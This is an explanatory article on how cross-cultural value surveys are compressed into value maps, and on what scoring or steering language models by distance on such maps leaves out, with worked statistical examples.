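# What value maps leave out when language models are scored by distance on them

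## Value surveys, value maps and scoring a model by distance

A value survey is a questionnaire about what people think is important, right or desirable, which researchers give to large samples of people in many countries. Each person's answers amount to hundreds of numbers. To make countries easy to compare at a glance, social scientists combine the answers into a few scales and plot each country as a point on a value map. AI researchers now use these maps to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask a model the survey's questions, plot its answers among the countries, and treat a short distance between the model and a country as a sign that the two share values. Some also prompt or train a model to reduce the distance. These methods all rely on a summary of the survey answers that leaves out much of the information in them.

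### What the surveys ask

The best-known source of such data is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan started in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study. It has since operated in more than 120 societies, in waves several years apart. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, so current maps use older answers.

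The questionnaire has about 250 questions, which yield between 400 and 800 variables, according to *World Values Survey*, an overview from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden. An item is a single question together with its answer scale. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers asked "How important is God in your life?" and took an answer from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). They also read out nineteen actions, including abortion, divorce, tax cheating and the death penalty, and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Another item offers only two answers: most people can be trusted, or you need to be very careful. A country mean is the average answer of a country's respondents to an item.

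### From items to axes

In countries where people rate God as very important, they also tend to reject abortion, take pride in their nationality and want more respect for authority. You can make a fair guess at a country's average on three of these items from its average on the fourth, so a single number could summarize much of what the four have in common.

Principal component analysis is one way to compute such numbers. The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each person or country and a column for each item, and puts the items on a common scale so that a ten-point question does not outweigh a two-answer one. The computer then finds the weighted combination of items on which the rows differ most. Next it finds another combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining differences. This can continue until there are as many combinations as items,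 but the researcher keeps only the top few.

Each retained combination is an axis of the map, and an item's loading is how strongly it is tied to an axis. The variance explained is the share of the differences in the data that the axes reproduce, and the residual is the part of the answers they don't reproduce.

Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved tendencies, called factors, influence people's answers, and that each item also has a part peculiar to itself. It models only the variation that the items share, whereas principal component analysis summarises all the variation. The two methods often give similar axes when the items are strongly correlated, and survey researchers use their names rather loosely. With either method, researchers commonly rotate the axes afterwards so that each item loads mainly on one of them. They then look at the items with the highest loadings on each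 axis and decide what to call it, for example "traditional versus secular-rational".

### Four systems

Inglehart's map grew out of a debate about modernization. A tradition from Karl Marx to Daniel Bell held that economic development transforms culture, while another from Max Weber to Samuel Huntington held that values endure and have an influence of their own. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, tested both claims on 65 societies and found evidence for each. Development is associated with more tolerance and trust, but a Protestant, Orthodox or Confucian heritage continues to shape a society's values as it develops.

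The version now in general use is the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which Inglehart developed with the political scientist Christian Welzel. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, its horizontal axis from survival values (economic and physical security, conformity) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation, quality of life). Ten indicators define the two axes, five apiece, as the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* sets out:

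- **Traditional versus secular-rational:** the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of whether children should learn obedience and religious faith or independence and determination.
- **Survival versus self-expression:** happiness, homosexuality, trust in people, signing petitions, and a choice among national goals such as fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech.

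Geert Hofstede derived his dimensions from a personnel survey at IBM. He joined the company in 1965 and surveyed the opinions of its employees in more than 70 national subsidiaries, with about 150 questions on pay, bosses and working conditions. According to the online Geert Hofstede exhibition, he noticed in the 117,000 questionnaires that secretaries answered differently from engineers, but that ranking the countries by either group's answers gave the same order. He therefore ran his factor analysis on country averages and found four dimensions, which he published in 1980: power distance (the acceptance of subordinate roles), uncertainty avoidance, individualism versus collectivism, and masculinity versus femininity. His stated purpose was to help groups of people who think differently understand one another.

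Hofstede and the psychologist Michael Harris Bond later added a dimension for long-term versus short-term orientation. In 2010 Hofstede added another, indulgence versus restraint, which he took from Michael Minkov, who had found it in World Values Survey data. A dimension can appear only if the survey includes questions about it. Minkov's data included questions about happiness and life satisfaction, while the IBM questionnaire had dealt mostly with working life.

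Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, worked in the opposite direction, from theory to questions. He reasoned that people everywhere must meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and secure the survival and welfare of their groups. From these three requirements he derived ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. His main questionnaire asks people to rate how important 56 specific values, such as social justice, are as guiding principles in their lives. He wanted it to help explain individuals' attitudes and behaviour.

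In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, drafted for the European Social Survey before its first round, Schwartz (2023) objected that Hofstede's dimensions separate national cultures but not individual people. Inglehart sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by their choice among national goals, which in Schwartz's view folds many distinguishable values into one score. Schwartz builds value scales himself, and he raised the concern that they can compress too much well before anyone put their questions to a language model.

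Moral foundations theory also began as a theory, in Haidt and Joseph's *Intuitive ethics* (2004), which set out to explain how innate intuitions could give rise to virtues that differ between cultures. The original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity; a 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) applied the theory to politics. It argued that American liberals value mainly the virtues built on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations, and that liberals often fail to recognise the other three as moral concerns.

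### Describing, scoring, steering

These researchers made their maps to describe populations, without language models in mind, and for that purpose losing detail is often harmless. Inglehart and Welzel (2010) acknowledge the loss in *Changing Mass Priorities*: "National means tell only part of the story." They also looked at the spread and skew of answers within countries, and concluded that differences between national averages mattered most for their purpose, which was to understand why some countries become democracies. A reader who wants to know something else about Italians can still go back to the original data.

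Researchers also use value maps to score language models. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map and measured the straight-line distance, or map distance, from each model to 107 countries and territories. The score uses each point in place of the survey answers behind it, and counts a short distance as agreement.

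An invented example shows how scoring by map distance can go wrong. Take a simplified axis that averages two ten-point items, the importance of God and the rejection of abortion (the usual scale reversed, so that 10 means never justifiable). Suppose a country's mean is 8 on both. A model that answers 8 and 8 has a map distance of zero, but so does a model that answers 6 and 10, rating God as only moderately important and abortion as never justifiable. The difference between the answers on each item, before they are combined into axes, can be called the item distance. For the second model, it is two points on each question.

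The ambiguity matters little when describing countries, because the two answers rise and fall together across real populations and few countries have answers of 6 and 10. A country's position on the axis is informative because of this correlation, which a language model's answers may not show.

The risk grows when a developer prompts or trains the model to approach the country's position. Any combination of answers that yields the right total gets a perfect score, including combinations that no population holds, and training may well change whichever answers are easiest to shift. In *Measuring the Machine*, a philosophy thesis on evaluating AI, Johnson (2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks "do not just measure, they shape what models appear to be". This effect is stronger when a developer also optimises the model for the benchmark.

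This may not happen in practice. A model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of the correlations in human opinion, so pushing it toward one conservative answer could also make its answers to related questions more conservative. Finding out whether it does would take an experiment, because the map distance is the same either way.

### Why compress at all

Given these risks, why not compare every answer and forget about axes?

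One reason is that a single survey item is an unreliable measure of the value behind it. Schwartz gives the example of choosing "protecting freedom of speech" as a national goal. Most people who choose it are presumably tolerant, but a member of an intolerant fringe group who fears the government might choose it too. He also cites a 1999 study by Clarke and colleagues, in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in Inglehart's list of goals substantially changed the number of people classed as materialists. The jobs item produces more materialists than the prices item when unemployment is high, and fewer when inflation is high. Combining several items reduces such effects if they don't all push in the same direction, but a recession that shifts half the items will also shift the axis.

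Combining indicators into axes makes scores for whole countries only modestly more stable. Inglehart and Welzel correlated countries' positions in one wave with their positions in the next and got .95 for the survival/self-expression axis and .92 for the traditional/secular-rational one. The ten individual indicators averaged .88. Some single items correlate even more strongly than the axes. For example, the share of people who never attend religious services correlated at .97 between two separate survey programmes in 22 societies. Averaging each country's responses removes most individual noise before anyone computes an axis, so I would not use noise reduction to justify compression when comparing countries.

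Readability is a better argument for using two coordinates. Several hundred variables for a hundred countries is more than anyone can take in, and the University of Denver notes, written to choose inputs for a computer model, say that including them all "would risk burying the model in excessive detail". Two coordinates can be plotted on a page, where a reader can see at once that a country has unexpected neighbours.

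The two axes also recur across surveys, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Inglehart found them in data from 43 societies surveyed around 1990. Inglehart and Welzel report that the same two emerged from the 1995–1998 surveys, which covered 23 additional countries, and again from those of 2000–2001.

The two axes accounted for over half of the variance between countries across dozens of variables, and for more than 70 percent in the ten indicators. The second figure is somewhat inflated because Inglehart chose those ten indicators to represent the axes. Neither figure covers disagreement within a country. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions". That goes well beyond these results, which leave up to half of the variance between countries unexplained.

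Finally, positions on the map correlate with measures that don't come from values questionnaires. Across all the societies with data, Inglehart and Welzel found that self-expression values correlate at .82 with a World Bank index of lawful and non-corrupt governance, at .81 with income per head and at .75 with a United Nations measure of women's empowerment. The average over ten social and political indicators, several of them indices of democracy, is .79, though it drops to .66 among rich countries alone. This is good evidence that the survival/self-expression axis measures something real, but not that the residual is empty, because an axis can predict the quality of government very well and still miss what a country's people think about abortion.

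### The procedure, step by step

Scoring a language model by map distance, and then steering it, involves the following steps:

1. Choose a value survey and the items from it that will count.
2. Average the answers within each country, either before or after computing the axes.
3. Reduce the items to a few axes, or adopt axes that a theory supplies, such as the moral foundations or Schwartz's basic values.
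4. Check measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to an axis in the same way in every group compared, which researchers dispute for several of these maps.
5. Put the same items to the language model and use the loadings from the human data to compute its position.
6. Choose a measure of distance and apply it to the model and the population.
7. Pick a target point and prompt or train the model to approach it.
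8. Go back to the answers that the axes discarded and compare the model with the population on those.

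## Choosing the questions and averaging the answers

Between 2010 and 2014, the sixth wave of the World Values Survey collected about 20 million answers to 258 questions from more than 85,000 people in 60 countries. De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, used these data to rebuild the Inglehart-Welzel map for 54 countries, following Inglehart's procedure. Their starting table has 540 numbers, one average per country for each of ten items. Choosing the items and averaging the answers therefore removes nearly all the detail before anyone computes an axis.

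### Ten items out of 258

The table below adds the answer scales for the ten indicators. It also gives correlations from the University of Denver notes, which show how closely each item's country means follow its axis across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s. The last column gives the lowest and highest country means that De Benedictis and colleagues found in the sixth wave.

| Item | Answers | Correlation with axis | Lowest and highest country mean |
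|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional versus secular-rational** | | | |
| Importance of God | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | .91 | 3.48 (China), 9.87 (Yemen) |
| Qualities to teach children | index from 1 (obedience, religious faith) to 5 (independence, determination) | .88 | 2.07 (Yemen), 4.26 (Japan) |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | .78 | 1.52 (Pakistan), 8.00 (Sweden) |
| National pride | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all) | .78 | 1.06 (Ghana), 2.18 (Taiwan) |
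| More respect for authority | 1 (good), 2 (don't mind), 3 (bad) | .72 | 1.06 (Ghana), 2.73 (Japan) |
| **Survival versus self-expression** | | | |
| National goals | 1 (order and stable prices), 2 (mixed), 3 (more say and free speech) | .86 | 1.28 (Tunisia), 2.24 (Sweden) |
| Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all) | .81 | 1.39 (Mexico), 2.26 (Iraq) |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | .78 | 1.13 (Armenia), 8.47 (Sweden) |
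| Signing petitions | 1 (have done), 2 (might do), 3 (never would) | .77 | 1.19 (New Zealand), 2.86 (Azerbaijan) |
| Trust in people | 1 (most can be trusted), 2 (need to be careful) | .56 | 1.33 (Netherlands), 1.97 (Philippines) |

Inglehart found the axes first and chose these items afterwards. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that his 1997 analysis used more than twenty variables, on subjects including politics, economic life and sexual behavior. According to the University of Denver notes, five indicators are enough to reproduce each axis.

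There was also a substantive reason to prefer items like these. Many survey answers fluctuate. A president's popularity, for example, can change from week to week. Inglehart and Welzel argue that attitudes linked to modernization last much longer and are easier to compare across countries because translation problems affect them less. That is a sensible way to choose items if the aim is to follow countries over decades.

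Trust is one of the ten items, but more than twenty unused items correlate more strongly with the survival/self-expression axis, including dissatisfaction with the household's finances (.89) and the belief that men make better political leaders than women (.88). Because so many items overlap, swapping one for another should move most countries only a little. Inglehart and Welzel report that more recent work measures this axis with a 12-item index and that the map hardly changes.

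This robustness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the replacements come from the same pool of correlated items. It shows that the choice within the pool matters little, but not what would happen with items from outside it. The Denver notes add some questions that are interesting in themselves, such as how often people think about the meaning of life and whether they are satisfied with the people in national office. Neither appears in the notes' long lists of items that correlate with the axes. A better test would use different questions, and Inglehart and Welzel cite one. Schwartz found very similar groupings among 76 countries using his own questionnaire, other kinds of samples and another method of analysis. That is good support for the groupings, but two maps can group countries the same way and still differ in what divides the groups.

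The rebuilt map of De Benedictis and colleagues uses the same ten items with different data. Two axes again explain 71 percent of the variance, but they line up with the items differently. Abortion, national pride and the importance of God now go with homosexuality and trust on the first axis, while happiness and national goals dominate the second. Russia and Ukraine are at the unhappy, materialist end of the second axis, and Japan is in the same quadrant as Estonia. De Benedictis and colleagues attribute the differences from the original map to a rotation of the axes. Rotating both axes together doesn't change the distances between countries, so those distances can stay the same even when the axis names no longer fit.

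The map does not directly measure most of the questionnaire's subjects. The World Values Survey lists gender roles, work motivations, democracy, good governance and environmental protection among its topics, and the seventh wave also has sections on corruption, migration, security, and science and technology. None of the ten items covers these subjects, unless one counts the choice among national goals as a question about democracy.

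In human populations, positions on the map still correlate with attitudes on some of these subjects, such as women as political leaders, but a language model's answers may not show the same correlations. Tao and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on only the ten items, yet they warn that the models' lean toward self-expression may lead users to convey more "support for gender equity" in emails and posts. The models may well support gender equity, but researchers would have to ask them about it to find out.

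### What an average hides

People in two invented countries rate how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first country, half answer 1 and half answer 10. In the second, half answer 5 and half answer 6. Both countries have a mean of 5.5, so the calculation uses the same number for each, although the first is sharply divided over abortion and the second is hardly divided at all. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, is 4.5 in the first country and 0.5 in the second.

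A language model that answers 5 would score well against either country. Its answer would be within a point of everyone's in the second country but at least four points away from everyone's in the first.

Averaging can hide the most disagreement when the mean is near the middle of the scale. With Armenia's mean of 1.13 on homosexuality, at most 1.4 percent of those who answered can have said 10, and only if everyone else said 1. Sweden's mean of 8.47 allows for up to 17 percent who said 1, but not for an even split between 1 and 10. A mean of 5.5 could come from near-unanimity or from exactly that split. A moderate country and a deeply divided one can therefore have the same coordinates near the center of the map.

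The mean also covers only the people who answered. In Yemen, 35 percent of the answers on homosexuality are missing, and in Algeria, 30 percent of the answers on signing petitions are missing. People who avoid a sensitive question may well hold different views from those who answer it.

When a question has only two answers, the mean preserves the share of respondents who gave each one. From the Dutch mean of 1.33 on trust, we can work out that about two thirds of Dutch respondents think most people can be trusted. But the mean doesn't show how trust relates to respondents' other answers. De Benedictis and colleagues give the example of two countries where half the people believe in God and half trust others. In the first country all the believers trust others, and in the second none of them do. Both countries have the same average and the same distribution of answers on each question, but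 believers in the first have a very different outlook from believers in the second.

They then estimated such combinations for all 54 countries. For each pair of items, they computed a partial correlation, which measures how two answers go together among a country's people when the other eight are held constant. They treated each country's results as a network, with the items as nodes and the partial correlations as links. The link between accepting homosexuality and accepting abortion appeared in every country, but others varied a good deal. For instance, the partial correlation between happiness and signing petitions has opposite signs in Pakistan and the United States.

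The distance between two countries in this scheme is the sum of two parts, one for how people answer each item and one for the network. The first part correlates at .89 with distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The second correlates at −.03, so the map contains practically no information about it. How much this matters depends on the pair of countries, because the network accounts for anywhere from 1.5 to 58.5 percent of the total distance.

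Pure noise would also produce a correlation near zero, and each network is based on a single national sample, sometimes of little more than 1,000 people. Some of the network distance is probably noise, but it can't all be, because countries with similar incomes, similar political systems or a common language also tend to have similar networks.

The original map uses principal component analysis, which takes into account how items correlate across country means but ignores how they correlate among people within a single country. The paper therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes the map as assuming that the items are independent of one another.

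### How much people differ within a country

To measure how much averaging removes, statisticians split the variance of an item (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts. One part reflects how far the country means lie from one another, and the other how far people lie from the mean of their own country. The between-country share, or intraclass correlation, is

between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance).

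Suppose half the people in every country answer 1 and half answer 10. This may be the most divisive question in the survey, but every country's mean is 5.5. The between-country share of the variance is therefore zero, and the question contributes nothing to an axis built from country means.

In real samples of 1,000 respondents per country, chance alone would make those means differ by one or two tenths of a point, and putting the items on a common scale magnifies these differences. The item still gets little weight, because an axis captures variation that several items share, and chance differences on one item don't correlate with the differences on the others.

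How large is the between-country share in practice? Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, looked at three datasets:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries;
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples totaling 42,359 people in 19 European countries;
- the World Values Survey, with representative samples totaling 84,887 people in 62 countries.

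Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values fit the idea of culture as something compatriots share. They also ruled out two other explanations for these results, that people judge themselves against their compatriots and that people use rating scales differently. Schwartz's involvement is notable because Inglehart and Welzel use his country groupings to support their map.

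Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, did the calculation for 243 variables from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 people in 59 countries. They had independent judges sort the items into subjects and then averaged the between-country share within each subject:

| Subject | Share of variance between countries |
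|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Even for sexuality, more than two thirds of the variance lies among people who live in the same country. The pattern was much the same when Palikot and colleagues grouped people by region, town or cultural zone instead. The choice of countries mattered more. After they added the European Values Study, which includes many more Western countries, the results correlated at only .60 with the original ones. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad ordering. Earlier estimates of culture's share, which they cite, range from 2 to 36 percent.

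A different questionnaire gave a similar ordering. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 8,000 people, mostly college students, in about 30 countries for *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*. Countries differed most on religion, family roles and ethnonationalism, and they differed more on these than on scales designed to measure values.

Religion and sexual morality are also prominent on the map, accounting for four of its ten indicators: the importance of God, religious faith as a quality to teach children, abortion and homosexuality. The map draws heavily on the subjects that separate countries most. Anyone who reads map distance as overall disagreement in values will tend to overestimate how far apart two populations are, because their answers overlap much more on other subjects, such as economic questions.

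Rescaling can add to this impression. The index of qualities to teach children correlates at .88 with the traditional/secular-rational axis, yet Palikot and colleagues found that country accounts on average for less than 10 percent of the variance in the survey's items about children's qualities. The share may be higher for religious faith, one of the four qualities in the index. Small differences between countries can produce a high loading if they are consistent and follow the same pattern as the other items.

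Inglehart and Welzel appear to contradict this when they write that "basic values vary far more between societies than within them". They draw the average standard deviation within countries as an oval that covers only a tiny fraction of their map. They say most nationalities lie at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians, who are at its center.

Part of the conflict arises because their evidence about differences within societies compares groups: men with women, urban with rural people, and graduates with everyone else. University-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as they are from other Americans, and almost four times as far from university-educated Japanese. This shows that nationality is a better guide to someone's values than education, but two compatriots of the same sex, education and town can still disagree about abortion.

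Combining items into an axis also raises the share of variance that lies between countries. Suppose country accounts for 25 percent of the variance in each of five items, and the country means correlate at .7 from item to item, while individual answers within a country correlate at only .15. Country then accounts for 44 percent of the variance in the sum of the five, because the national differences add up while much of the individual variation cancels out. Inglehart and Welzel's claim about positions on the map can therefore be roughly right even though most of the disagreement on each question is between people from the same country.

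### Patterns among countries and patterns among people

Since the axes come from country means, the loadings describe how countries differ, and individual people may not differ in the same way. Assuming that a relationship among groups also holds among the individuals in them is the ecological fallacy, which William Robinson described in a 1950 article.

An invented survey has two ten-point items, the importance of God and satisfaction with life. Three countries have means of 3, 5 and 7 on both items, so the more religious countries are also more satisfied. Within each country, half the people score one point above the mean on God and one point below it on satisfaction, and the other half do the reverse, so the more religious people are less satisfied. An axis built from the country means would add the two items together. In the first country, half the people would score 4 + 2 and the other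 half 2 + 4, so everyone would get a 6 and the axis would not show the only thing they disagree about.

Such relationships vary between countries in real data. In the networks of De Benedictis and colleagues, the partial correlation between happiness and the importance of God had one sign in at least 30 of the 54 countries and the opposite sign in at least 18. These counts include weak correlations, so they probably exaggerate the contrast, but they give little reason to expect the same rule to hold for individuals in every country.

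The fallacy matters for language models because a model answers the questionnaire as a single respondent would, but researchers place it on the map using loadings computed from nations. Tao and colleagues ask the model to answer as "an average human being" born and living in a given country. When a country's answers to an item are split between 1 and 10, no such person exists for the model to imitate.

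Inglehart and Welzel reply that critics have misread Robinson. He showed that a relationship found at one level of analysis need not hold at another, which is no objection to calculating averages. Income per head and the fertility rate are also averages over individuals, and social scientists have long accepted them. Although no woman has 1.6 children, a country with that fertility rate will probably lose population without immigration.

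They also point to what the averages predict. Besides the correlations with governance and women's empowerment, national scores on self-expression values correlate at an average of .77 with ten measures of economic development. Inglehart and Welzel also took each country's self-expression score in 1990 and adjusted it for how democratic the country had been in the mid-1980s. The adjusted scores account for just over half of the variance in how far countries then moved toward or away from democracy.

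National averages can be stable and predict national outcomes well even when people within each country disagree about almost everything. For example, if only 5 percent of an item's variance lies between countries, a sample of 1,000 people per country still keeps sampling error to just 2 percent of the variance in the country means.

The defense works because democracy is a property of a whole country, so it makes sense to compare it with a national average. A chatbot, though, talks to one person at a time. A developer might still want a single default answer for a country, and one reason to choose the mean is that it minimizes the average squared distance from the population's answers. That reason depends on squaring the distances. In the country that splits evenly between 1 and 10, the average unsquared distance is 4.5 points whether the model answers 1, 5 or 10.

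## Reducing the answers to a few axes

After averaging, each country has ten numbers, which the map reduces to two coordinates. This loses some information, but we can use Pythagoras' theorem to calculate exactly how much disagreement a map distance leaves out.

### Map distance, item distance and residual distance

Standardizing the answers puts the items on a common scale by subtracting the average over all countries from each answer and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized answer of 1 is one standard deviation above the average country. Let x be the list of a population's standardized answers, y the model's list, and d = x − y the list of differences. The item distance is the length of d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

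In the simplest kind of map, an axis is a list of weights, one per item, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying the answers by the weights and adding up the products gives the coordinate. Two axes are at right angles if the products of their weights, item by item, add up to zero. Such a map is an orthogonal projection, P. It splits d into a part Pd that lies in the plane of the axes and a part d − Pd that is perpendicular to the plane. The length of the first part is the map distance, and the length of the second is the residual distance. They are the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the item distance:

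(item distance)² = (map distance)² + (residual distance)²

Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once (P² = P), and an orthogonal projection is symmetric (Pᵀ = P), so the inner product of the two parts, Pd and d − Pd, is dᵀPᵀ(d − Pd) = dᵀ(P − P²)d = 0.

Since squares are never negative, map distance can't exceed item distance, so a model and a country that are far apart on such a map must disagree on some items. If they are close together, they may agree on everything or disagree on a great deal.

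Suppose an axis weights each of four standardized items by 1/2, so that the squared weights add up to 1. A population answers (1, 1, 1, 1). Model A gives the same answers, and model B answers (2, 0, 2, 0). The population and model A score ½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2 on the axis, and model B scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so both models have a map distance of zero. Model A also has an item distance of zero. Model B differs from the population by 1 on every item, upward on two and downward on the other two, so its item distance is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, all of which is residual.

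These could be four real questions from the traditional versus secular-rational axis, with higher scores more secular. The averages below come from the 54 countries that De Benedictis and colleagues analyzed. The standard deviations are invented: 2 points each for the importance of God and abortion, 0.3 for national pride, and 0.4 for respect for authority.

| Item | Average | Population and model A | Model B |
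|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God (10 = very) | 7.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Abortion (10 = always justifiable) | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| National pride (1 = very proud) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| More respect for authority (1 = good) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Model B's answers are less religious and less patriotic than the population's, but more opposed to abortion and more in favor of authority. The gap is two points out of ten on both God and abortion. Each answer is within the range of real country means, so checking the items one at a time for implausible values would not reveal a problem.

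With four items and one axis, there are three independent ways to change the answers without moving the point. With ten items and two axes, there are eight.

### Stretched and slanted axes

Published maps often use other scales. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) converts its scores to the coordinates of the published Inglehart-Welzel map using x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, where PC1 and PC2 are the first two principal components.

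The added constants shift every point equally and so don't change distances, but the multipliers do. If the squares of PC1's weights add up to 1, two sets of answers that differ by 1 along PC1 and nowhere else have an item distance of 1 and a map distance of 1.81. Map distance can therefore exceed item distance unless each coordinate is first divided by its multiplier. The multipliers also make a horizontal gap count for 12 percent more than a vertical gap that was equal before scaling.

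Statistics programs often also divide the scores on each axis by their standard deviation so that both axes have the same spread. If the first axis has four times the variance of the second, this doubles the weight of the second relative to the first. Rescaling does not recover the residual, and Model B still has the same coordinate as the population.

Oblique axes, which are not at right angles, cause a different problem. For scores a and b on two axes, the usual distance formula is √(a² + b²). Suppose the axes meet at 60 degrees. A difference of length 1 that points halfway between them scores 0.866 on each, so the formula gives a distance of 1.22. A difference of length 1 at right angles to that one, in the same plane, scores 0.5 on one axis and −0.5 on the other, for a distance of 0.71. Both distances are wrong because the axes partly measure the same thing, and the formula doesn't correct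 for the overlap. For axes that meet at an angle θ, the correct squared distance is (a² + b² − 2ab cos θ) / sin² θ, which gives 1 in both cases.

*Testing an EU-Candidate's Place on the Maps* applied promax, an oblique method that allows axes to be correlated, to the answers of 92,289 people in 68 countries. Such axes can be easier to interpret because real attitudes may be correlated too, but straight-line distances computed from them need to be corrected for that correlation.

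### What the 71 percent describes

Johnson writes that the Inglehart-Welzel axes "explain about 71 per cent of the variance between societies", and the map rebuilt by De Benedictis and colleagues has the same share. The figure applies only to country means on the ten chosen indicators.

Two axes would reproduce 20 percent of the variance in ten standardized items even if the items were uncorrelated, so part of the 71 percent is not evidence that the items are related. The share also falls when researchers analyze more variables. *Exploring the Unknown* gives "over half" for Inglehart's larger original set. *Two-Dimensional Models of Cultural Differences* (Fog, 2023) collected 92 variables from 33 published studies covering 125 countries. Its main analysis kept 87 variables and 47 countries, and two factors accounted for 49 percent of the variance.

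The axes reproduce some items much better than others. The square of an item's correlation with an axis is the proportion of its variance that the axis reproduces. With the Denver correlations, this proportion is 83 percent for the importance of God (.91²) but only 31 percent for trust in people (.56²). Two countries can therefore have the same survival/self-expression score but quite different levels of trust.

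The missing 29 percent of variance also understates the missing distance, because variance is measured in squared units. For ten standardized items, the squared item distance between two countries averages about 20, twice the total variance, with 14.2 on the map and 5.8 in the residual. Taking square roots gives typical distances of 3.8 on the map and 2.4 in the residual, so the missing distance is nearly two thirds of the distance shown.

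The first axis reproduces a smaller share of the variance among individual people than among countries whenever answers within a country correlate more weakly than country means do. If n standardized items all correlate with one another at r, the first axis reproduces (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of their variance. In the earlier example of five items, with correlations of .7 between country means and .15 within countries, one axis reproduces 76 percent of the variance in the country means. The figure is 43 percent for all respondents pooled, whose answers correlate at .29, and 32 percent for people within one country.

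Those percentages assume that each person has their own position on the axis. Knowing only a country's point reveals even less about the people who live there. The highest between-country share that Palikot, Haas and Kryś found was 31 percent, for questions about sexuality. Even if all ten items separated countries that strongly, the countries' positions on the map would account for only about 22 percent of the differences between people (71 percent of 31 percent).

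None of these figures applies to a language model, whose answers weren't in the data. Suppose the four items in the earlier example correlate at .6 across countries. The axis then explains 70 percent of the variance, much as the real map does. In each residual direction, the countries have a standard deviation of √0.4, or 0.63, so model B's residual of 2 is more than three standard deviations from the average. If countries followed a normal distribution, fewer than one in 500 would be that far out in that direction. The 70 percent figure is therefore a good reason to expect that no country will answer like model B, but it isn't a reason to expect that no language model will.

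### Small differences that predict well

The residual may be important even though countries differ so little on it. The same issue arises in regression, when statisticians predict an outcome from many correlated measurements. They often replace the measurements with their principal components and drop those with little variance, assuming that these matter little for the prediction. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, calls this assumption a misconception and gives four counterexamples.

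The clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. Two of the measurements are the surface temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapor. They usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. But the difference measures humidity, which affects cloud height. Jolliffe tested this with data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, adding sea-surface temperature as a third variable. The last component was roughly the difference between temperature and dew point. It accounted for 0.4 percent of the variation and was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

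The other three come from published work. In a study that predicted the onset of the monsoon from ten weather variables, the most useful components were the eighth, the second and the tenth, although the tenth accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance. In an economic example, two necessary components accounted for 0.25 and 0.04 percent of the variance. In a chemical engineering example, one of the six components that mattered accounted for 0.06 percent.

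Variance describes how much the measurements differ from one another. It is calculated without reference to the outcome, so it can't show what a component is good for. Religiosity and opposition to abortion may be related the way temperature and dew point are. Their sum separates countries well, but predicting which religious countries will liberalize their abortion laws may require the difference between them.

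Jolliffe picked these examples to refute a rule, so they don't show how often it fails. *On principal components and regression*, however, starts from the observation that outcomes often correlate highly with the leading components even when there seems to be no logical reason for it, and offers a probabilistic explanation. If you know nothing else about an outcome, a leading axis is more likely to predict it than a later one. Only a test can show whether the residual of a value map predicts anything.

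### How many axes to keep

There are several rules for deciding when to stop adding axes:

- The eigenvalue rule keeps every axis that captures more variance than a single standardized item.
- A scree plot shows the variance of each axis in descending order, and the researcher stops where the curve levels off.
- Parallel analysis keeps only the axes that capture more variance than the matching axes in random data of the same size.

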